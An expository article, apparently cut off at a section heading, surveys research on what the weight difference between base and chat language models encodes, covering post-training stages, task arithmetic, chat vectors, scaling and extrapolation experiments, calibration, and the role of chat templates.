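# What the weight difference between base and chat language models encodes

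## Base checkpoints, chat checkpoints and the difference between their weights

The weight difference between a base and a chat language model is the result of subtracting the base model's weights, the numbers it stores, from the chat model's. A *base checkpoint* is the saved state of a model at the end of pretraining, when it can do little except continue text. A *chat checkpoint* is the same model saved after its publisher has trained it further to answer users; many publishers call this version "instruct". Companies often release both, so anyone with enough disk space can compute the difference. Researchers have used it to repair models that lost their safe behaviour and to constrain further training, and many of them call it an alignment vector or a safety vector. Whether those names are accurate depends on the training that produced the difference.

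### From base to chat

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Its layers then multiply these lists by *weight matrices*, which are grids of numbers set during training. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion parameters, has 168 of them, not counting the matrices that convert tokens to numbers and back (Altaf, 2026, *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*).

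Pretraining sets a model's weights by training it on one task, predicting the next token, over an enormous amount of text (about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1). The resulting base checkpoint continues whatever text it receives. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3* includes a sample in which a base checkpoint continues "This is a test" with an announcement from the emergency broadcast system.

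Post-training covers everything that happens between the base and chat checkpoints. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on prompts paired with good answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, but developers often count errors only on the answer, as Altaf did when training small models on 10,000 instruction examples.

Preference training comes next. Here each prompt has two answers, one marked as better. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, the loss for one pair is

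−log σ( β [ (ℓ(better) − ℓ_ref(better)) − (ℓ(worse) − ℓ_ref(worse)) ] )

where ℓ is the log-probability that the model in training gives to an answer, ℓ_ref is the same quantity for a frozen copy from before the stage, σ is the logistic function and β sets how steeply the loss responds. The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the better answer, relative to where it started. For OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), this stage used 378,301 pairs, according to Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*.

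In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and each answer receives a reward. The reward may come from a second model that approximates human preferences, or from a program that checks the answer. Shiromani used the second method in a small RL run on 7,473 school mathematics problems. The model made four attempts at each problem, and an attempt received a reward of 1 if its last number matched the correct answer.

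### One difference, several stages

For every weight matrix, the weight difference is

Δ = W_chat − W_base

Suppose the publisher ran the three stages in order. Adding and subtracting the intermediate checkpoints changes nothing, so

Δ = (W_SFT − W_base) + (W_DPO − W_SFT) + (W_chat − W_DPO)

Each bracket is the change that one stage made. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024) write in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* that Δ, which they call the delta parameters, fully reflects the effects of post-training. For the weights, this is true by construction, since the base weights plus Δ are the chat weights. If a publisher used SFT to teach the format of a conversation, polite phrasing, tool use and refusal of dangerous requests, and then used RL to improve arithmetic, Δ contains all of these changes in the same grid of numbers, with no labels to show which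 change was for what.

The training stages contribute very unequally to the weight difference. Ai2 released a checkpoint after each stage of Olmo-3-7B Instruct, and Shiromani measured how far each stage moved the weights as a fraction of their overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares). The table also gives what Shiromani calls leverage, which is how much more the stage's change shifts the model's next-token probabilities than a random change of the same size would.

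| Stage of Olmo-3-7B Instruct | Size of the change | Entries that stayed identical | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 16% | 1% | 5.7 |
| DPO | 0.09% | 67% | 6,165 |
| RL with checkable answers | 0.11% | 61% | 665 |

Altaf found the same imbalance in OLMo 2 1B, where SFT moved the weights by 9.8% and the two later stages moved them by less than half a percent each. The full difference between base and chat matched the SFT change alone in size and shape, to within 0.001. In these models, a method that uses only the largest parts of Δ will mostly find changes made by SFT.

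The leverage column shows that DPO changed the outputs far more than SFT did per unit of movement, so the small weight changes in later stages don't mean that those stages hardly matter. But leverage is a rate, and multiplying it by the squared size of each change still gives SFT a total effect about thirty times that of DPO. This rough calculation treats the random baseline as equal at both starting points.

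RL does not always change the weights less than SFT does. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) also reports that RL moved the weights much less than the SFT before it, but *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compares variants of Qwen3-14B and finds that RL changes are about as large as those from SFT, with roughly 98% of parameters changing in every variant. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) instead finds that RL and preference training update only 5 to 30% of parameters. Part of the disagreement probably comes from number formats. Publishers usually store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps about three significant digits, so rounding can erase small changes. When Shiromani repeated the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B at higher precision and then rounded the result to bf16, 48% of the entries matched their starting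 values exactly, the same share as in the official release.

The stages of post-training may change the weights in different ways as well as by different amounts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, tracked the internal states associated with two faults, repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), through controlled post-training. SFT substantially altered the small set of internal directions that carried each fault, while reward-based training mostly kept those directions and changed how often or how strongly the model used them. If this holds for other behaviours, Δ is the sum of both kinds of change.

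### Task arithmetic

The idea that a weight difference is something one can add and subtract comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They defined a *task vector* τ as the weights after fine-tuning on a task minus the weights before, and edited models by the rule

θ_new = θ + λτ

where θ stands for all the weights of a model and λ is a single number, chosen on held-out data. With λ = 1 and the original weights, the rule simply returns the fine-tuned model. Other choices give new models without any training.

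Subtracting a task vector can reduce a behaviour. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, rose only slightly, from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect. Adding task vectors can combine skills. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, adding two vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models, and adding all eight kept 91.2%. Scaling a vector controls the strength of its effect, but *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that subtracting too strongly can damage general abilities.

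It is not obvious that this should work, because a neural network is far from linear. The usual explanation starts from the fact that fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. For a small change τ, the output f on an input x is close to its first-order expansion:

f(x; θ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ) + τ · ∇f(x; θ)

The gradient ∇f describes how the output responds to a small change in each weight. Within this approximation, doubling τ doubles the change in the output, and the effects of two vectors add.

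Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested the explanation and found it incomplete. They added the same eight task vectors to CLIP models and to the models' first-order expansions. For one model, average accuracy rose from 48.4% before editing to 71.4% with the real network and 57.1% with the expansion, so the nonlinear part accounts for some of the gain. They argue that task arithmetic needs *weight disentanglement*, which means that each task vector changes the output only on its own task's inputs. Their models came close to this near the pretrained weights, but the tasks interfered more once the scaling factors rose above 1. Untrained networks lacked the property, so pretraining must produce it.

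Their definition assumes that the tasks have separate inputs. This is reasonable for photographs of cars and pictures of digits, but much less so for the ingredients of Δ, because a single user request involves the reply format, the tone, the willingness to help and the judgement of whether to refuse all at once. The results on CLIP therefore do not show that these ingredients act independently.

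A small weight change can also do serious damage. Altaf replaced the real Δ of Qwen3-0.6B with random numbers, matched in size for each matrix. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from the base checkpoint's 59.5% to between 4 and 6%, whereas the chat checkpoint, which has the real Δ, scored 64.5%.

When the rule is applied to a chat model, λ multiplies everything together:

W_base + λΔ = W_base + λ(change from SFT) + λ(change from DPO) + λ(change from RL)

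Halving λ halves the contributions of refusal, formatting and arithmetic training to the weights. Ilharco and colleagues could use two scaling factors in some of their experiments because their vectors came from separate training runs. Someone with every intermediate checkpoint could likewise scale the training stages separately, but this would not separate two aims that the publisher pursued within one stage.

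### Two tools for looking inside a matrix

Many of the attempts to take Δ apart rely on the *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece maps one input direction v to one output direction u, with a strength σ, the singular value. The pieces are ordered by strength, so one can keep the strongest few and drop the rest. How much of the matrix this preserves depends on the matrix. In an SFT update of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Altaf found a few strong directions and many weak ones. The strongest held 4.2% of the update's squared size, against 0.6% for random noise, but reaching 90% took 54% of all directions.

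*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, applies the same idea to training. It freezes the original matrix W and learns an addition BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Unlike full fine-tuning, LoRA produces a low-rank update by design.

### What goes in depends on the publisher

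The Δ for Llama 3.1 includes the effects of explicit safety training. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, aimed at both helpfulness and safety, on public instruction data and more than 25 million synthetic examples. The safety data include both adversarial and borderline prompts, because Meta wanted the model to refuse fewer harmless requests. Meta also rewrote safety responses to follow guidelines on tone. The training that Meta labels as safety therefore encourages refusal in some cases, discourages it in others, and also affects the model's tone.

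Mistral AI describes its chat model very differently. In Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3* the company calls the model a "quick demonstration" that the base model is easy to fine-tune, and states that it "does not have any moderation mechanisms". The same version added support for function calling, that is, for operating outside software. For the first version, Mistral AI's *mistralai Mistral 7B Instruct v01* card names publicly available conversation datasets as the training material. Such conversations may well contain refusals, so the Δ need not be empty of safety. But a method that subtracts these two checkpoints and calls the result a safety vector is assuming something the publisher disclaims. (The disclaimer itself came late: 404 Media, in *260 Million AI Company Releases Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions on Murder*, found that Mistral added it after the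 release, once a researcher had posted examples of the model's answers.)

One base model can also have several weight differences, one for each chat model trained from it. Ai2 made the Tülu 3 series by applying its own post-training to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The model card for Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 70B SFT* includes a warning about "limited safety training". Subtracting the same Llama base from Meta's chat checkpoint and from Ai2's gives two different vectors, and there is no basis for treating one rather than the other as "the" alignment direction of that base.

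The change in behaviour from base to chat checkpoint varies between models. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models social dilemmas in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference, such as whether to cover one's hair when visiting a home in Afghanistan. The chat checkpoints of Llama 3.1 sided with the preference more often than the base checkpoints did, and Qwen3 showed a milder shift in the same direction. The chat checkpoints of DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards the custom. Each model's Δ includes whatever produced these shifts, even though they don't concern refusing harmful requests.

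### A public pair is not a controlled experiment

Isolating the effect of safety training on the weights would require training two copies of a model identically except for the safety data. Base and chat pairs from public repositories do not allow this comparison, because the difference between their weights includes every change made by post-training.

Sometimes the released base model is not the checkpoint that the chat model was trained from. Altaf compared the released SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B with the main release of its base model and found a cosine similarity of 0.00 between the weights, where a true parent and child score 0.99 or more. The real parent appears to be a checkpoint from late in pretraining, published on a separate branch, which matches at 0.995. Stable rank, a common summary of matrix shape (the total squared size divided by the share in the strongest direction), did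 not reveal the mismatch. It was 0.077 of its maximum for the false difference and 0.080 for the genuine SFT change.

Even when the base checkpoint is the chat model's true parent, some of the difference between their weights might have appeared whatever the training taught. Altaf trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code, with equal numbers of tokens, and the three updates had almost the same stable rank. Altaf also trained one model on real preference labels and a control on the same pairs with the better and worse answers swapped in a random half of them, which leaves no overall preference to learn. Only the first learned the preferences, picking the better answer in 65% of new pairs, compared with 51% for the control. Yet the strongest directions of the two updates overlapped by 0.27, about as much as those of two runs on real labels with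 different random seeds (0.28). The model was small, the preference training was mild, and the control shared half its labels with the real run, so the result may not hold for a commercial chat model. But it suggests that a good part of a weight difference can come from training on certain text, regardless of what the training was meant to teach.

Researchers have nonetheless built on Δ with conflicting assumptions. Safe LoRA, a method for protecting models during fine-tuning, uses Δ to identify safe directions in weight space. The RESTA paper, which restores safety by adding a vector, describes Δ as mixing safety with helpfulness. Is Δ a safety vector, a general chat vector, or a mixture of separable parts?

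## What happens when the whole difference is added, scaled or extrapolated

One way to find out what Δ contains is to add it to a model in different amounts and see which behaviours change. Researchers have added the whole difference to models that never had chat training, applied only a fraction of it, and continued past the chat checkpoint in the same direction. Most of them wanted a substitute for post-training that takes less compute, rather than to analyse Δ, so they measured helpfulness and skill in detail but safety only occasionally.

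### Adding Δ to a model in another language

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, wanted a Chinese chat model without the cost of preference training in Chinese. They took the 13-billion-parameter base checkpoint of Meta's Llama 2, continued its pretraining on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, and added the difference between Meta's own two checkpoints:

θ_new = θ_Chinese + (θ_Llama-2-chat − θ_Llama-2)

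For comparison, they fine-tuned the same Chinese model on about 80,000 prompts with answers from GPT-4. They also applied the same Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning to Meta's chat checkpoint. GPT-4 then rated each model's answers to 80 translated questions from 0 to 10, and GPT-3.5 judged whether replies to 200 prompts in each of seven risk categories were safe.

| Model | Answer quality | Unsafe, insults | Unsafe, crime | Safety prompts answered in Chinese |
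|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese pretraining, fine-tuning | 6.13 | 66.0% | 37.5% | 99.9% |
| Chinese pretraining, Δ added | 7.03 | 13.5% | 8.0% | 62.6% |
| Chinese pretraining, fine-tuning, Δ added | 7.37 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Chat checkpoint, Chinese pretraining, fine-tuning | 6.46 | 13.0% | 14.5% | 99.9% |

Adding Δ improved both instruction following and safety, and it did better than fine-tuning on both. But on prompts about physical harm, the model with Δ gave unsafe replies 5.5% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the fine-tuned model.

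Adding Δ also made the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. When asked how to get each new password in a bank's system, the fine-tuned model suggested brute-force attacks, while the model with Δ declined and explained that bank passwords are private. On role-play prompts designed to get around safety training, 46.6% of the fine-tuned model's replies were unsafe, compared with 23.0% for the model with Δ.

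Adding Δ also gave the fine-tuned model the ability to hold a conversation over several turns, even though its fine-tuning data contained only single exchanges. In one example dialogue, it recalled a "lightning bolt" that the user had earlier asked it to remember, while the chat checkpoint that had gone through Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning did not. A single example doesn't show how reliably Δ transfers this ability.

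The drop in toxicity is weak evidence that Δ contains safety training, because a model can apparently become much less toxic just by learning to write like an assistant. Huang and colleagues gave the models the openings of Chinese texts, many of them toxic, and scored the continuations with Perspective API, a tool that rates offensive language from 0 to 1. Adding Δ lowered the average score from 0.16 to 0.07. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers lowered it to 0.09, but the fine-tuned model still gave unsafe replies to two thirds of the insult prompts. The insult and crime prompts are better evidence, because the two models differ widely on them.

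Adding Δ disrupted the language of the models' replies. They often replied in English, and did so more on safety prompts than on ordinary questions. A second model given Δ, the publicly released Chinese-LLaMA 13B, replied in Chinese to 65.0% of ordinary questions but only 20.9% of safety prompts. When Huang and colleagues asked their own model about obtaining drugs, it refused in English. Perhaps the refusal examples in Llama 2's post-training were mostly in English, so Δ linked English more strongly to refusals than to ordinary answers. Huang and colleagues did not test this.

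With half of Δ added, Chinese-LLaMA answered 99.9% of safety prompts in Chinese, but its quality score dropped from 7.07 to 4.61 and unsafe replies to insult prompts rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. A fine-tuned version of the same model lost nothing at half strength. It scored 7.89, gave unsafe replies to 1.5% of insult prompts and always answered in Chinese. But that version had already scored 7.58, with 5.0% unsafe replies, before any of Δ was added. The effect of a given amount of Δ therefore depends on what the model receiving it can already do.

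The team also replaced Meta's difference with two others, computed from the same Llama 2 base and the chat models Tulu 2 and Xwin. These gave quality scores of 6.85 and 7.28, close to the 7.03 from Meta's difference. Such differences therefore seem to commonly encode instruction following, whoever did the post-training. The team ran only the quality test on these variants, so it is unknown whether the same is true of safety.

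### Adding Δ to a newer base

A publisher that updates its base model normally has to repeat the post-training. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, tried to skip this step by adding the Llama 3 weight difference to the Llama 3.1 base. They report that the resulting 70-billion-parameter model reaches about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 chat model's average score.

The 95% figure depends as much on the old chat model as on the method. On the same twelve benchmarks, Llama 3's own chat checkpoint averages 76.2, which is also 95% of the official Llama 3.1 chat model's 80.1. The model made by adding Δ to the Llama 3.1 base averages 75.9. The addition almost exactly reproduced the old chat model's average score, but it didn't recover the improvements from Meta's newer round of post-training. This is clearest on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the old chat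 model scored 50.0%, the model made by addition 49.8% and the official new one 66.2%.

The twelve benchmarks cover general knowledge, science questions, mathematics, programming, tool use, multilingual mathematics and instruction following. The instruction-following benchmark, IFEval, checks whether a reply obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit. Its score rose from 66.2% for the new 70B base to 83.9% with Δ. None of the benchmarks measures safety, so the results don't show whether refusal transferred equally well.

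Some of the gains probably come more from a change in how the model answers than from greater skill. The 70B Llama 3.1 base solved 1.3% of the school mathematics problems in one benchmark, and 92.3% after Δ was added. The 8B base, a much weaker model, solved 50.0%. The 70B base can hardly be worse at arithmetic than the 8B, so its low score must reflect how it responded to the prompt or how its answers were parsed. A large jump after adding Δ therefore does not necessarily mean that Δ contains mathematical knowledge.

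Cao and colleagues argue that the effects of Δ are close to additive. They predict the score of the new model as

score(new base) + score(old chat) − score(old base)

and find that the prediction explains over 99% of the variation across more than 500 measurements per model size. The fit is less informative than it looks, because benchmarks differ so much in difficulty that any sensible guess would correlate strongly with the results. A simpler guess does better on the main 70B scores. On the eleven benchmarks with a score for both bases, the additive formula misses by 5.8 points on average. Assuming that the new model scores the same as the old chat model misses by 1.2. On API-Bank, a test of tool use, the formula gives 60.6%, the old chat model scored 85.2% and the new model 82.9%. For these skills, then, adding Δ does not put a fixed gain on top of whatever the base scored. It brings the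 model to about the level of the old chat checkpoint.

A model can retain facts from pretraining and gain chat behaviour when the chat difference is added. In another experiment, the team continued pretraining Llama 3.1 on an invented biography of a "Dr. Fantasy", then added the chat difference. The resulting model correctly answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the biography, while the official chat model answered none correctly. The 8B version also followed instructions slightly better than the official one, scoring 73.9% against 71.5% on IFEval.

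### From left-to-right models to diffusion models

The most demanding transfer so far is to a model that generates text in a different way. An ordinary, or *autoregressive*, language model produces one token after another from left to right. A *diffusion* language model starts with every position in the reply masked and fills in positions over many rounds, in a flexible order. Developers often make diffusion models by training an autoregressive base model further on the new task. Dream-7B, for example, started from the base checkpoint of Qwen2.5-7B.

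Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, added the ordinary Qwen2.5 chat difference to the base version of Dream-7B, with a scaling factor tuned on one benchmark. The IFEval score rose from 49.7% to 59.2%, and accuracy on MATH-500, a selection of 500 competition problems, rose from 20.8% to 40.2%. Dream's own diffusion post-training had reached 63.0% on IFEval and 38.4% on MATH-500. A good part of Δ therefore still works in a model that no longer writes from left to right, so instruction following in Δ probably doesn't depend on details of next-token generation.

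The transfer has limits. Adding the corresponding difference to DiffuCoder, a diffusion model for programming, slightly lowered two of three scores. For a pair from NVIDIA and Mistral AI, the team prompted the resulting model in the donor's chat format because the recipient's special-token embeddings had not received the update. Transfer in the reverse direction also failed. Adding Dream's post-training difference to the Qwen2.5 base reduced its accuracy on school mathematics from 62.5% to 56.0%. The team also could not transfer the changes from large-scale continued pretraining on mathematics or code, which were 70 to 82 times larger than the post-training differences. They tested instruction following, reasoning, mathematics, coding and questions about medical images, but not safety.

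In one controlled experiment, they fine-tuned the autoregressive and diffusion versions of a model on the same 100,000 mathematics examples and compared the two weight differences. Their cosine similarity was 0.009, where 0 means the directions are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. But when they applied each difference to the diffusion base model, the resulting changes in its activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes a text) were far more similar.

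Two weight differences can point in unrelated directions and still produce similar behaviour, so the angle between them does not show whether their content differs. This weakens a common argument from orthogonality. Cao and colleagues found that the Llama 3.1 chat difference and the difference for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were nearly orthogonal, and took this as support for the idea that separate kinds of information sit in separate directions of weight space. But Qin and colleagues found even clearer orthogonality between differences produced by identical training data.

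### Going only part of the way

Adding different fractions of the weight difference Δ to the base model gives a series of models between the base and chat checkpoints. If a behaviour changes steadily along this series while the prompt stays fixed, its cause is in the weights.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, used this to study a side effect of chat training. They asked models to produce answers at random with stated probabilities, for instance A 70% of the time and B 30%, and called each model 200 times. They measured the error as the total-variation distance between the observed shares P and the target shares Q:

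TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

OpenAI's GPT-4o always answered A on this example, which gives an error of 0.30. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. But when asked to write out the target probabilities in a single reply, it was off by an average of only 0.03 across five tasks.

One experiment tested whether Δ is responsible by evaluating W_base + αΔ at six values of α, always with the same prompt of worked examples. For OLMo 2 7B, Δ was only the weight change from SFT, and for Qwen2.5-7B it was the whole difference between base and chat.

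| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, sampling error | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, sampling error | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5, probability of the top answer | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Both models became worse at sampling as α grew, and kept getting worse past the released checkpoint. Further training alone does not explain this. Qwen2.5-Coder, which started from the same base and was trained on trillions more tokens without instructions, had an error of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base and 0.540 for the chat model in its usual format. Safety training doesn't seem necessary for the effect. The error also rose for Mistral-7B-v0.3, from 0.20 to 0.45, although its publisher says the chat version has no moderation.

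In the released OLMo 2 checkpoints, the error rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. DPO added about as much error as SFT, although in the smaller OLMo 2 1B it moved the weights only a small fraction as far. Jang and colleagues point out that each stage builds on the previous one, so these figures don't show what DPO would have done without SFT.

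Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, followed the same path for several sizes of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 and for Llama 3.1 8B. They measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For Gemma 3 12B on a hard test of general knowledge, calibration error rose from 0.02 in the base checkpoint to 0.53 in the chat checkpoint, while accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. Instruction following on IFEval improved along the path as calibration got worse.

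The behaviours changed at different rates, though. For the two largest Gemma models, accuracy peaked between the base and chat checkpoints, more than 4 points above the chat version. With Llama 3.1 8B, stopping 90% of the way from base to chat left accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks almost unchanged (51.0% against 50.7%) but cut the calibration error from 0.198 to 0.074. Most of the overconfidence on those tasks therefore appeared in the last 10% of the path.

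Hu and colleagues also measured safety along the path. Toxicity increased towards the base model, while scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, stayed stable. The stable scores suggest that post-training leaves dangerous facts in place and changes what the model does with them. Neither measure tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

### Going past the chat checkpoint

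If moving from one checkpoint to the next improves a model, moving further in the same direction might improve it more. ExPO, a method from Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, rests on this idea. It takes a model θ₁ after preference training and the SFT checkpoint θ₀ that it started from, and computes

θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

The formula comes from assuming that the released model θ₁ lies on the line between θ₀ and a better model θ₂, so that θ₁ = (1 − γ)θ₀ + γθ₂ for some γ between 0 and 1. Solving for θ₂ gives the formula above, with α = 1/γ − 1.

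Whether θ₂ really is better depends on the local shape of the objective. Let Ω(θ) be a score for how well a model matches human preferences. For a small step, the first-order expansion is

Ω(θ₁ + αΔθ) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + α ∇Ω(θ₁) · Δθ

where Δθ = θ₁ − θ₀. The score rises if the last term is positive, that is, if the preference score is still increasing at θ₁ in the direction that training has been moving. Zheng and colleagues think this is common, because preference training usually includes a penalty for straying from the starting model and so stops early.

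Unlike Δ, this difference excludes the changes from SFT, which made up nearly all of the weight change in the Olmo models. If ExPO's models are similar, even half of the preference-training difference is a tiny step, so a first-order argument is much more plausible for that step than for the whole of Δ.

The team applied ExPO to twelve public models, using a separate reward model to choose α between 0.1 and 0.5, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a GPT-4 baseline. The win rate is how often GPT-4 picks the tested model's answer. Because GPT-4 tends to pick longer answers, the benchmark also has a length-controlled win rate, which statistically adjusts for this tendency.

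| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| tulu-2-dpo-70b | 15.4% → 23.0% | 21.2% → 25.7% |
| internlm2-20b | 36.1% → 46.2% | 24.9% → 27.2% |
| zephyr-7b-alpha | 6.7% → 10.6% | 10.0% → 13.6% |

All twelve models improved on both the raw and the length-controlled measure. For internlm2-20b, the raw gain was 10.1 points but the length-controlled gain was only 2.4. Both figures come from the same answers and the same judge, GPT-4, and differ only in the adjustment for length, so most of the extra wins came from GPT-4's preference for longer answers. Averaged over the twelve models, the raw gain was 4.4 points and the length-controlled gain 2.1, so adjusting for length removes about half of the apparent improvement. This share varies a lot between models and is almost zero for zephyr-7b-alpha.

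The length bias comes from the preference data. In the data that the team used for their own training runs, preferred answers averaged 319 tokens and rejected ones 277, so a model can lower its loss partly by writing more. When the team trained on 40% of the data and then extrapolated, even a very small α made the answers much longer, without a lasting gain in reward. Training on 20% gave a better direction to extrapolate, and the extrapolated model reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.3%, compared with 17.3% for a model trained on all the data. Zheng and colleagues warn that ExPO can amplify "spurious features" in the difference along with the intended ones, and give length as the main example.

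Their tests concern preferred answers, conversation and general ability, not harmful requests, so the "alignment" they extrapolate is mostly helpfulness as a reward model sees it. (LoX, a later method, extrapolates part of a weight difference for the sake of safety.)

Extrapolating the wider difference, from base to chat model, tends to make the model worse. When the team started from the base checkpoint of Mistral-7B-v0.1 and moved past its instruct version, the reward fell. They suggest that SFT does not optimise for human preference, so moving further in its direction need not produce responses people prefer. Hu and colleagues also found that going beyond the chat checkpoint degraded performance catastrophically. But Cao and colleagues added the Llama 3 difference to the Llama 3.1 base, scaled it up to 1.5, and saw only a gentle decline from a peak near 1. They added a difference taken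 from another model in a straight line, whereas Hu and colleagues mostly interpolated along an arc between a model's own two checkpoints. It is unclear whether the models or the methods explain the disagreement.

### Why one scaling factor cannot separate the ingredients

These experiments show that adding Δ changes many behaviours at once. Someone who adds the whole difference to make a model safer will probably also change how it follows instructions, how varied and confident its answers are, and perhaps which language it replies in. The experiments do not identify which part of Δ is responsible for which behaviour.

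Multiplying the weight difference Δ by a single factor scales every part of it equally, so instruction following and refusal would rise together whether the weight changes behind them were independent, overlapped heavily or could not work without each other. Telling these cases apart requires models that combine the two sets of changes in different proportions.

Such models are easy to make when the two vectors come from separate training runs. Cao and colleagues combined half of the Llama 3.1 chat difference with half of the difference for a medical model. Compared with adding the medical difference alone, this combination raised the IFEval score from 75.4% to 82.3% but lowered the score on anatomy questions from 84.4% to 75.6%. With only one base and one chat checkpoint, nobody can combine separate vectors for refusal and instruction following in this way.

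Two behaviours can change at different rates as Δ is scaled even if they share a cause. When Huang and colleagues halved Δ, the English replies almost vanished while part of the instruction following remained. But their models always chose the most probable next token, so a small shift in probability could flip a reply from English to Chinese at its first word. A gradual change in a shared cause could therefore produce the abrupt change in language.

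The rise in unsafe replies at half strength is just as ambiguous. Halving Δ may have weakened refusal itself, or the model may have stopped responding as an assistant reliably enough to refuse anything. The second explanation would fit the simultaneous drop in its quality score.

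## The share of the chat template and reply format

A chat model has to detect where the user's message ends and its reply should begin before it can help or refuse. The *chat template*, a fixed pattern of markers that software wraps around every message, marks this boundary. Post-training teaches the model to use the template, so Δ includes whatever weight changes that requires. The template also makes the two checkpoints hard to compare, because researchers usually test the chat model with the template and the base model on plain text.

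### What the template adds to a prompt

In the Llama 3.1 template, a special token marks the start of the text. Each message then opens with a header (the word "system", "user" or "assistant" between two more special tokens) and closes with an end-of-turn token. After the user's last message, the software adds a header for the assistant. The model writes its reply after this header and has to produce an end-of-turn token itself to stop. *ASIDE* (2025), a study of how to make models separate instructions from data, points out that these special tokens are not used in pretraining.

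Other publishers use different markers for the same purpose. All stages of post-training rely on the template, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning therefore all change the weights using text in this format, so splitting Δ by stage does not separate the template's effect from the rest.

### Special tokens in the weights

A model turns each token into numbers by looking up its row in the *embedding matrix*. If a token never occurs in pretraining, pretraining puts nothing useful in its row. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models whose chat markers started with random rows, which did not change until a phase called mid-training. This caused no trouble in the smaller model, but the training of the larger one became unstable. Its developers solved the problem by setting each new row to the average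 of the rows for the word pieces that spell out the marker, and then training only the embeddings and the output layer for 100 steps.

When a base checkpoint's embedding rows for the chat markers are untrained, the same rows of Δ contain everything the chat model's embeddings have learned about the markers, minus the arbitrary starting values. The clearest case is an 8-billion-parameter NVIDIA diffusion model that Qin and colleagues studied. The rows for the two markers that open and close a turn are exactly zero in its base checkpoint, so those rows of Δ equal the chat model's embeddings.

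This base model solved 77.4% of the tasks in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with plain prompts, but only 4.9% inside the chat template. It failed to detect where the user's turn ended, so it repeatedly wrote out the role labels as text. However, its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 64.7% to 78.2% with the template. The 3-billion-parameter version has nonzero rows for the template's markers in its base checkpoint, and its HumanEval score fell less, from 64.6% to 39.6%.

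The choice of template can determine whether adding a weight difference appears to work. Qin and colleagues added the chat weight difference from Mistral AI's Ministral 3 to NVIDIA's 8B base model, leaving out the rows for tokens that mean different things in the two models. For example, one token number stands for padding in Ministral and for the end of a turn in NVIDIA's model. They tested the result on 20 IFEval prompts. With NVIDIA's template, it fell into loops on 12 prompts and scored 17.9%. With Mistral AI's template, whose markers had received the update, it looped on one prompt and scored 60.8%.

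Each embedding row in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 of the model's about 8 billion numbers, so the rows for a handful of markers hardly affect the size of Δ. An analysis limited to the matrices inside the layers misses these rows completely. But the layers also have to learn how to process the markers, and those changes are in the same matrices as all the others.

### Comparing two models on different prompts

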